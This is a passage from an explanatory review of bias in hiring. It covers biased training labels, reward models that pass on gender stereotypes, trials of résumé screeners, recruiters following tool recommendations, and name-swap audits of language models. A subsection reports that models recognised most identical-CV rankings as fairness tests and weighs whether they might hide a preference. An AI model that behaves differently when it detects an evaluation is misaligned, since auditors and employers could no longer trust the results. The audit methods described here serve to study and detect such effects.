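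They propose choosing the inputs instead of cleaning them. Working with admissions staff, they drew up 396 measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of a reference, and had a language model score every application on them. A model trained on these measures treated the male and female versions almost identically, and the proportion of women it selected stayed stable as $b$ grew. The test favours this approach, because the officers had based the original scores largely on the same criteria. Biased labels can still distort the weights. If women more often have experience in public service, for example, a model trained on labels that mark women down will give public service too little weight.

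### From biased preferences to a language model

Developers of general-purpose language models often train a reward model on judgements about which of two answers is better, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested whether a language model can acquire prejudice this way. The task was to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The descriptions of the person differed only in the names and pronouns, which indicated gender.

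A language model produced the original preferences, which followed gender stereotypes 52% to 58% of the time. The researchers switched a growing share of the rest until every preference was stereotypical. They trained conventional reward models on 400 of these preference pairs and used them to select training answers for three open language models. The more biased the preferences, the more often the language models recommended the stereotypical job. The bias also spread to film recommendations, although the altered preferences concerned only jobs.

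Reward models built from a rubric passed on little of the bias. The rubric includes an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the reward model had little way to learn to favour stereotypes. The comparison is not quite even, however, because the rubric models were trained on only 200 of the biased pairs, and also on unaltered preferences on other tasks, which may have diluted the bias.

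## Trials of trained screening tools and of recruiters who use them

Employers' records are messier than the scores in those simulations, because recruiters are inconsistent and an interview can later show that a decision was wrong. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that a model trained on biased hiring records can therefore be less biased than the recruiters who produced them, if their decisions were inconsistent enough.

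### When noisy decisions help a model

Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of applicant for an interview. Type 1 passes the interview with probability $p_1$ and type 0 with a lower probability $p_0$, but the recruiter is prejudiced in favour of type 0. Random influences, such as the recruiter's mood or which recruiter opens the file, sometimes outweigh the prejudice. The recruiter therefore picks type 1 with probability $q$, which Cowgill assumes is at most one half.

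The firm records a 1 for everyone who received an offer and a 0 for everyone else, whether they failed the interview or never had one. A model trained on these records predicts $q p_1$ for type 1 and $(1-q)p_0$ for type 0, and then always picks the type with the higher prediction. It picks the better type if

$$q p_1 > (1-q)p_0, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{p_0}{p_0+p_1}.$$

If $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_0 = 0.3$, the threshold is one third. When recruiters pick type 1, the better type, 40% of the time, type 1 scores 0.24 in their records and type 0 scores 0.18, so the model always picks type 1. When they pick type 1 only 25% of the time, the scores are 0.15 and 0.225, so the model never picks it. The model then does worse than the recruiters, because their inconsistency gave type 1 an occasional chance.

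Cowgill's claim that large biases need less noise to correct is true only if a larger bias means a larger gap in quality between the two types. The threshold falls as that gap grows, so the model most easily corrects the mistakes that sacrifice the most quality. If the gap stays the same, a stronger prejudice lowers $q$, and it takes more noise to bring $q$ back above the threshold.

The condition also shows that noise can help applicants with foreign surnames if they are clearly better than the people recruiters choose over them, but not if they are equally good. If $p_1 = p_0$, the threshold is one half, and a recruiter with any prejudice falls short of it. The model then always prefers the favoured group.

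Cowgill also considers a case where the interviewers are prejudiced too and undervalue type 1's successes. If this second bias is large enough, no amount of noise in selection helps. In the example, if interviewers recorded fewer than half of type 1's passes, the model would prefer type 0 even if recruiters had chosen at random. Scores from paid annotators have a similar problem, because no later interview can contradict them.

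A developer who relies on the usual accuracy checks could choose the wrong data. Consistent, prejudiced recruiters are easy to predict, so a model that copies them fits the records better than one that corrects noisy recruiters. Cowgill also warns against using experts' labels, since experts tend to be more consistent and may be no less biased.

### A field trial of a résumé screener

Cowgill tested a screening tool at a large multinational company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained the tool on several hundred thousand applications from the previous four years to predict who would receive an offer. Its inputs were education, work history, skills and the words in the résumé. Such models generally leave out names and demographic data.

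About 40,000 people applied during the trial, which lasted roughly a year. The tool estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. A virtual coin flip determined whether each of these applicants got an interview automatically or went through the usual human screening. Everyone with a lower score went through the usual screening. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

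Human screeners would have interviewed many of the 800 anyway, so the informative cases are those that the tool approved and the humans would have rejected. Nobody can pick these people out one by one in the automatic group, but the coin flip makes it possible to work out how they did on average. Let $Z$ be 1 for applicants who got the automatic interview, $T$ be 1 for those interviewed and $Y$ be 1 for those who passed. The pass rate of the extra people interviewed is

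$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[T \mid Z=1] - E[T \mid Z=0]}.$$

About 50% of the tool's choices got an interview under human screening, compared with about 80% under the coin flip, where the rest withdrew. With 400 people in each group, the coin flip would lead to 120 extra interviews. Of the extra people interviewed, 37% passed, which would mean about 44 extra offers.

They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the tool and the humans approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by lines of code added and deleted. This measure is crude, though the company reviewed all code and did not reward people for writing more of it.

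According to Cowgill, the tool increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious universities and people without a referral or previous experience. The gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, as the theory predicts. This last claim is the hardest to assess because the March 2020 draft is unfinished, and its sections on differences between applicants and on the role of noise have headings but no text.

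The trial guaranteed interviews to applicants the tool scored highly and denied nobody an interview because of a low score, so it does not show what would happen to the other 39,000 if interviews depended on its scores alone. A tool can rank some overlooked talented applicants at the top and still mark down applicants with foreign names further down the ranking.

Cowgill points out that a model may give inexperience a negative weight and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters penalised them even more. Inspecting the weights shows whether the model treats a trait as a drawback, but to learn whether adopting the model harms people with that trait, one has to compare it with the recruiters it replaces.

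### Giving unfamiliar applicants a chance

In Cowgill's model, the firm learns about neglected applicants by accident, but a firm can also set out to learn about them. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, compare a conventional screening model with one that selects some applicants because the firm knows little about people like them. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a gambler has to divide plays between the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) and machines that might pay better (exploration).

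The data come from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The working-paper version (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020, revised 2024) describes 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of them at the written stage, and a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

The conventional model predicts whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, and selects those with the highest predictions. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

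$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{E}[Y \mid x] + 1.96\,\sqrt{(x-\bar{x})^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar{x})}.$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's features, $\bar{x}$ is the average applicant and $V$ measures how much the training data vary along each feature. The square root is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted 12% chance of being hired, but the square root is 1 percentage point for the first and 5 for the second. Their scores are about 14% and 22%, so the second gets the interview. Adding the result to the training data shrinks the bonus for similar applicants.

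Both models were initially trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, then selected as many people from the 2018 and 2019 applications as the recruiters had.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Estimated share of those selected who would be hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

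Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants, so their share of the conventional model's selections was about a third of their share of the pool, while their share of the exploring model's selections was nearly twice their share of the pool. Both models selected people who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, though the exploring model's advantage was slightly smaller.

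The hire rates for the two models are estimates, because this was not a live trial and nobody interviewed most of the people the models chose. The researchers calculated the rates by giving more weight to interviewed applicants whose profiles recruiters seldom chose. If people with a certain profile had a 5% chance of an interview, each one interviewed counts as 20 applicants. The method fails if recruiters noticed something about the people they interviewed that is missing from the data.

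The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants chosen by the stricter ones should have done better at interview. They did no better, which makes the estimates more credible. The recruiters' judgment also looks poor, because among the people they interviewed, those they were most likely to choose did no better than the rest.

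The reason the conventional model selected so few Black and Hispanic applicants is less clear. It learned only from people who had been interviewed, so bias reversal could have favoured Black and Hispanic applicants. They may have done worse at interview because of prejudiced interviewers or for other reasons, or the model may have had too few examples to recognise the strong candidates among them. The working paper acknowledges that hiring outcomes depend on managers' discretion and may be biased. Performance ratings would have been a useful check, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a rating.

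An exploration bonus favors applicants of rare kinds, whether or not they face prejudice. Asian applicants made up 58% of the pool and 57% of those the recruiters selected, but only 43% of those the exploring model selected. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model's inputs, the Asian share of those selected rose to 63% and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. Exploration would therefore help applicants with foreign surnames where they are scarce but could hurt them where they are common, regardless of how recruiters treat them.

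Exploration does not make the labels fairer. If interviewers mark down people with Turkish surnames, the exploration bonus for these applicants will shrink as unfair rejections accumulate, and the model will become confident in a biased prediction.

The researchers also tried forcing the conventional model to select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. The estimated hire rate dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The researchers attribute the drop to the timing of the quota, which applied to each batch of 100 applicants and so required about one Black or Hispanic selection per batch, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none. A quota over a longer period might reduce the hire rate less.

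### People who see a tool's recommendations

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Resume Builder poll which found that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Whether human review makes screening at the other 79% any less biased depends on how reviewers respond to biased recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues recruited 528 people in the United States online and asked them to choose three of five applicants to interview. Four applicants were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who did not choose the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The résumés indicated race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. The researchers had first checked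 that the work histories were about equally good. Participants had four minutes for each choice.

Participants made the first choice alone and the next three with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers set the level of bias in these recommendations. In the moderate conditions, they based it on a test of three real language models, which ranked white applicants first about three-quarters of the time. The table shows how often participants chose two white applicants, across 1,526 usable choices.

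| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One white applicant and one other | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favouring white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| White applicants only | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favouring the other group | 25% | 23% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

Participants matched the tool's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted only a little when it was extreme. They did this whichever group the tool favoured, so they were not just using it as an excuse for their own preferences. Neither hiring experience nor scores on a test of unconscious associations between race and status helped predict who would follow the tool. Even participants who called the recommendations poor changed their choices. When the tool recommended only non-white applicants for high-status jobs, these participants were 45% less likely to favour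 white applicants than when they chose alone.

The study's design made it easy to follow the tool, because all four qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants gave up nothing by doing so and had little else to go on. Recruiters would probably overrule the tool more often if they could see that it had passed over a much stronger candidate. The participants were also not professional recruiters and had no stake in the result. But many real shortlists do include candidates who are nearly equal, and in those cases a small penalty for a surname decides the outcome.

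Taking the test of unconscious associations before the task seemed to shift choices by about 13% towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the effect needs more testing before it can be considered a remedy.

Wilson and colleagues report that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people amplify or correct a tool's bias. Of these, the study most relevant to surnames is Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), which gave 260 participants a tool that favoured either German or Turkish candidates.

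If people move towards a tool's recommendations, a fair tool should make their decisions fairer. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, tested this with real applicants for a web developer job. They asked 507 technology workers, most with hiring experience, to score four applicants each from 0 to 100. Some evaluators saw first names, some saw no names, and some saw first names and a score from a commercial AI tool that had assessed the applicants' written interview answers.

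When evaluators saw names but no AI scores, men averaged 74.5 points and women 71.6. Without names, the gap was 0.2 points, so the evaluators were reacting to gender rather than to differences in the applications. With names and AI scores, the gap was 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance. The tool had given women and men similar scores, 32 and 30 on average.

The paper's claim that showing the scores closed the gap is slightly stronger than its evidence supports. The relevant comparison is between the gap with AI scores and the gap without them, and on average the two did not differ significantly ($p = 0.22$). At the 90th percentile, the gap moved by 6.6 points in women's favour ($p = 0.02$). Employers hire from this part of the distribution, but this is one significant result among four.

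The tool's low scores pulled the evaluators' average down from 73 to 56, but evaluators did not just copy the tool, as only 8% of their scores were within five points of its scores. The change was clearest among evaluators who believed that men are better at web development. They scored women 5.6 points below men without the AI scores and only 0.6 points below with them. An independent score seems to have replaced some of these evaluators' gender-based guesswork, as the theory of statistical discrimination would predict.

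Avery and colleagues also calculate that the AI scores would need a bias of about 25% against women before the use of AI left fewer women among the very highest-rated applicants than human assessment alone. The figure is that high partly because women were more likely to complete an application when told that AI would assess it, and men less likely. An applicant with a foreign surname who would apply either way gets no such benefit to offset the tool's bias.

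### Why an accurate tool may get less scrutiny

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a reason to expect that recruiters will catch a tool's mistakes less reliably as the tool improves. Checking an application takes effort, and a recruiter who trusts the tool has less reason to make that effort.

In a simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model, a correct decision earns a recruiter 1 point, and a careful check subtracts 0.2 points but always reveals the right answer. A recruiter whose tool is right 85% of the time expects 0.85 points from following it and 0.80 from checking, so they follow it. If the tool is right only 75% of the time, following it yields an expected 0.75 points, so the recruiter checks. The recruiter with the worse tool therefore ends up more accurate, at 100% compared with 85%.

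Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 résumés each for a job that required mathematics. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each had a correct answer. Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with a tool knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the part that counted.

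Every kind of tool improved accuracy on average. But recruiters with the 75% tool were more accurate than those with the 85% tool, and spent longer on each résumé. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence, but less clear for the decision to interview or not. Most of the difference came from more experienced recruiters.

The trial measured mathematical ability, not bias against any group, so its relevance to surnames is indirect. A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whose applications it gets wrong. Among 100 applicants, 20 of them with foreign surnames, a tool that is 85% accurate could misjudge 5 of the 80 with domestic surnames and 10 of the 20 with foreign ones. If recruiters become less careful because the tool is usually right, they will also be less careful with the applicants with foreign surnames, half of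 whom the tool misjudges in this example.

### How a model's output becomes the next model's labels

Employers retrain screening tools on recruiters' new decisions, but by then the recruiters have seen the old tool's scores, so their decisions partly reflect those scores. In Cowgill's trial, screeners who did not know the tool's choice agreed with it in 60% of cases, leaving aside applicants who had withdrawn, compared with 85% among screeners who knew that it had recommended an interview. A firm that checked its tool against the second set of decisions would see agreement rise by 25 percentage points even though the tool had not changed.

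A simple calculation shows what this does to a penalty for a foreign surname. Suppose recruiters give weight $w$ to the tool's score and $1-w$ to their own judgement, which deducts $d$ points. Suppose also that the tool passes on a share $\rho$ of whatever gap was in its training labels. If $g_t$ is the gap in the labels after round $t$, then

$$g_{t+1} = (1-w)\,d + w\rho\, g_t.$$

With an initial gap of 10 points, $w = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the gap settles at about 9 points if recruiters remain as prejudiced as before, so the loop preserves the bias without enlarging it. If the firm replaces its recruiters with completely unprejudiced ones, so that $d = 0$, the tool still passes their predecessors' bias on to them. The gap in the new recruiters' labels is 4.5 points after one round, 2.0 after two and 0.9 after three. If they rely on the tool more heavily, with $w = 0.9$, the gap is still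 5.3 points after three rounds.

A cut-off can make the loop amplify bias. In the earlier callback example, the gap in the labels kept every Black-named applicant off the shortlist. If recruiters read only the shortlist and the firm records everyone else as rejected, the next training set will contain no positive labels for Black-named applicants.

The same can happen in Cowgill's model of the two types. Once a tool always picks type 0, $q$ is zero, and no type 1 applicant gets the interview that would show the tool is wrong. Cowgill notes that algorithms, by making decisions consistent, may remove the variation that made it possible to learn from human records. A first model trained on inconsistent recruiters might therefore reduce bias but leave later models with less and less variation to learn from.

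None of the trials described here retrained a live tool on decisions it had influenced and then measured the bias of the new version. Wilson and colleagues observed four choices per person, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour. The working paper by Li, Raymond and Bergman comes closest. Their models updated after every 100 applicants for 16 months, and the share of Black and Hispanic applicants chosen by the exploring model showed no clear downward trend. But the models could learn only from applicants whom the company's recruiters had also interviewed. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five results. The recruiters never saw the models' scores, so the scores could not influence the decisions that the models learned from.

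The researchers also ran a simulation in which each model learned from everyone it selected. They made Black applicants steadily more successful during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed. The exploring model soon came to select Black applicants almost exclusively. The conventional model eventually did the same, but much more slowly, because it selected very few Black applicants at first and so had little data with which to correct its predictions.

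## Tests that change only the applicant's name in language-model screening

The tools in those trials were trained on employers' own records. General-purpose language models usually are not, and outsiders can rarely inspect their training data, so researchers test the models' behaviour instead. In a name-swap audit, they give a model the same application under different names and compare its decisions. This is a correspondence experiment with a model in place of the employer, and it identifies the effect of the name for the same reason. Researchers can change only the name because a model that receives each CV in a separate request cannot detect the duplicate, whereas an employer might notice it.

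The audits described here find bias in some models, but none traces it to any annotator, because an audit does not show where a bias came from.

### Ratings, yes/no decisions and rankings

Auditors use three main test formats. In a rating test, the model scores each application separately, for instance from 0 to 100. This picks up differences too small to change most decisions. In a yes/no test, the model decides whether to invite each applicant, and only pairs in which it accepts one version of an application and rejects the other are informative. In a ranking test, the model compares several applicants at once. This resembles drawing up a shortlist, but the result can also depend on the order in which the prompt lists the applicants. Some audits combine formats; *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses both rating and ranking.

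The wording of the question can even change which group is favoured. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, on 120 real CVs that indicated the applicant's gender through a first name or pronouns. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, yet most of the models offered women less pay. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed the bias in the opposite direction.

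### Earlier audits that partly disagree

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three text-embedding models adapted from Mistral-7B, an open language model: E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. They put different first names at the top of 554 CVs, always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They measured how similar each CV was to each of 571 job descriptions and selected the closest 10% for each job.

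White names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White male names did better than Black male names in every test. These percentages show how often the differences were significant, not how large they were.

The result also depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black male names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the two groups' shares of the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan replaced the white names with ones as rare as the Black names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The embedding models' scores may therefore partly reflect how common a name was. If so, a rare foreign surname could put an applicant at a disadvantage whatever origin it suggests.

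In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had chat models rate CVs. Their VoxDev summary of the published study, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), covers OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The models scored about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

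GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants would qualify. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify than white men, and Black men 1.4 percentage points less likely.

In both studies, Black men did worse than white men, but the results for women conflict. An and colleagues' results also show why auditors should examine race and gender together. With men and women combined, GPT-3.5 scored Black applicants only about 0.07 points lower than white applicants on average, so a comparison by race alone would have missed most of the penalty for Black men.

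### A change of direction after 2023

The largest comparison of models is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Most of the names came from the experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues. Fourteen models played the role of a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

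Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which a model accepted only the white-named applicant, $c$ the number in which it accepted only the Black-named applicant, and $n$ the total number of pairs. The gap in percentage points is

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

For GPT-3.5, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was $100 \times 510/24{,}024 = 2.12$ points in favour of white names. Negative gaps in the table favour Black names.

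| Model | Applicants accepted | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
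| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. With 14 models tested, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are weak enough that they could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

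The racial gaps are small in relative terms. GPT-3.5's gap in percentage points is about the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among large employers, but GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so its selection-rate ratio was about 0.98. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was about 0.93. An employer with few interview slots could not use a model that accepts half of all applicants, and the audit does not show how the gap would change under a stricter standard.

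The evidence for a change between generations is also weaker than one would expect from the number of pairs, because it depends on a single older model. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. An and colleagues also found a penalty for Black men in most of their five models, even though four of them date from 2024. This finding and Gao and colleagues' result on race could both be right, because Gao and colleagues combined men and women in that test.

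Given the same instructions, GPT-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the test of race but 45% in the test of gender. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is more than ten times the largest racial gap in the table.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the later stage of training that often relies on people's ratings of a model's answers. They think GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for white names from its training text, later post-training overcorrected this preference, and the newest methods are bringing models closer to neutral. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and they offer a similar explanation.

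This remains a hypothesis. Developers also changed the training text and the size of the models over the same period. Size may matter, since Meta released both Llama models in the table in 2024 but only the smaller one clearly favoured Black names. A direct test would run the same audit on one model before and after post-training. If the hypothesis is correct, human raters influenced how models treat names by judging a chatbot's answers, not job applications.

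### Five newer models with no clear demographic gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three others (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra). They put 12 invented CVs under 40 names, ten each for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, decided whether to shortlist it, and ranked applications in groups of four. The researchers did the same with loan applications and emergency patients.

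One study planned 36 comparisons, testing Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white names, and female names against male names, in three formats and three settings. About two of these would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the study used a stricter standard, which none of the 36 met. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale. The gap in yes/no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded gaps larger than about half a percentage point in either direction.

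A test that finds no gap may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by adding gaps of known size, called planted disparities, to the rankings of emergency patients and seeing whether their analysis recovered them. A planted gap of 0.50 came out as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, both clearly different from zero. Gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 came out as 0.08 and 0.03, which the analysis could not distinguish from zero, so it could miss a small bias.

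They also calculated equivalence bounds. An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out a gap of zero. An equivalence test asks whether they rule out a gap larger than some margin $m$ that the researchers set in advance. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the measured gap and $SE$ its standard error, the test rules out a larger gap when

$$|\hat{\Delta}| + 1.645 \times SE < m.$$

The margins came from Lukk's study of charitable aid, in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. For hiring ratings, $0.047 + 1.645 \times 0.023 \approx 0.085$, just below the margin of 0.090 points. For rankings, $0.008 + 1.645 \times 0.027 \approx 0.052$ places, below the margin of 0.067. With a gap of 0.067, an applicant would lose one place in every 15 rankings. The ranking result is slightly less convincing than it looks, because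 the researchers decided to collect most of its data after seeing that their first sample was inconclusive.

These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that Qwen3.5-397B favoured Black names by about one point. Both audits include that model, but Vohra and Ravikiran report the yes/no gap only as an average across their five models. A one-point gap in one model would move that average by just 0.2 points.

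The researchers also caught an error in their own work. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black names appeared to lose 0.32 points, but this part of the experiment had paired Black names with weaker applications more often than white names. When they compared the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points. An audit that reuses a small set of CVs can easily produce a false finding of bias in this way.

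### When a model recognises the test

In the simplest ranking test, a model ranks four copies of one CV that differ only in the applicant's name. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. The models also tied every time when the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence that the models are racially unbiased, or that they noticed a test of racial bias and hid a preference. An employer who tries this test before buying a tool will get a reassuring answer whether or not the tool is biased.

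The researchers also showed the models the earlier requests and asked an open-ended question about their purpose. The models described 89% of the rankings with identical CVs as a test of fairness or bias, and the figure was the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood varied.

To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran built rankings from four applications of different quality. Each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position, so bias would show up across many rankings even though no single ranking looked like a test. The models identified a fairness test in only 2% of cases. When given a multiple-choice question, they did so in 70% of cases, but they also chose that answer for 74% of similar rankings that contained no contrast between groups, so offering "a test of fairness" as an answer had evidently prompted them to choose it.

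### Position in the list

The largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which applicants were listed, not from their names. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or one place in every nine rankings. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender on rankings. The difference is too uncertain to establish that position matters more, but the effect of position seems to be at least comparable.

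Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices shifted towards the start of the list as researchers added answer options. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in recommendation systems, which are more likely to select a relevant item if it appears early in the prompt.

Small models can be far more sensitive to the order of names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five of them which of two given names better completed a sentence, such as one about someone filling out tax forms. The odds of choosing the name presented first were between 2.5 and 22 times as high as they would have been without a preference for position. Gender, age and popularity generally had smaller effects, and race the smallest. The researchers state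 that all the models leaned towards white names, but their statistical results show this for only three. They acknowledge that the task is contrived, and it involves no CVs.

If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, a preference for early positions can become a bias against people whose surnames come late in the alphabet, such as Zhang or Yıldız. Shuffling the list turns this bias into noise, and averaging the results of several shuffled lists reduces the noise.

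### Names and model-written summaries

Employers may also use a model to summarise CVs for recruiters. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries with GPT-4o mini and three open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They gave each invented CV eight names, one male and one female for each of four racial groups, and paired it with real vacancies. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job. The researchers told the models to call the applicant "they", and the summaries almost never included the name.

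Changing the applicant's name had little effect on the facts, the length or the average tone. It affected the fourth sentence more, mainly in a small share of cases with the three open models. For one applicant to a chief executive job, Llama wrote about the "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and about "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that measures how far a text presents someone as acting on their own initiative scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

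The researchers then had two models score how well each applicant fitted the job, from 1 to 10. Suppose that $k$ of the eight versions of an application reach the employer's cut-off. The share of pairs in which one version passes and the other fails is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

For example, if six versions pass, 12 of the 28 pairs (43%) disagree. The table shows the average disagreement at a cut-off of 6, using summaries written by Gemma.

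| What the scoring model read | Scored by GPT-4o mini | Scored by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the models scored the CVs directly, some groups consistently did better than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, this pattern almost disappeared, but individual applicants' results became less stable. Comparing group averages would not reveal the instability introduced by the summary, although it could still cause an applicant to lose an interview.

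Much of this instability would occur without a change of name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, rerunning the model with the same name also did. Nghiem and colleagues suggest using repeated runs to find the applications that most need human review. If recruiters judge applicants from these unstable summaries, the name could also influence the labels in training data, even though the recruiters never see it.

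### Foreign surnames outside the United States

The audits above use names that signal race to Americans, and most of the Black names do not suggest that the applicant is an immigrant. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) used names closer to those in the European field experiments. In June 2023, GPT-3.5 received 1,920 vacancies from the Flemish public employment service, each with 18 CVs that were identical except for the name. Everything was in Dutch, and every CV gave the applicant's nationality as Belgian. The model rated how likely it would be to invite each applicant, from 1 to 100.

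Applicants with Dutch names averaged 67.6 points and the others 65.9. The table's third column shows what the ratio of invitation rates would be if an employer invited everyone with at least 75 points. The last column shows the ratio found in earlier experiments with human recruiters in Belgium, if Lippens reports one for a comparable group.

| Names | Points relative to Dutch names | GPT-3.5 ratio at a cut-off of 75 | Belgian recruiters' ratio |
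|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European | −2.4 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Asian | −2.2 | 0.81 | – |
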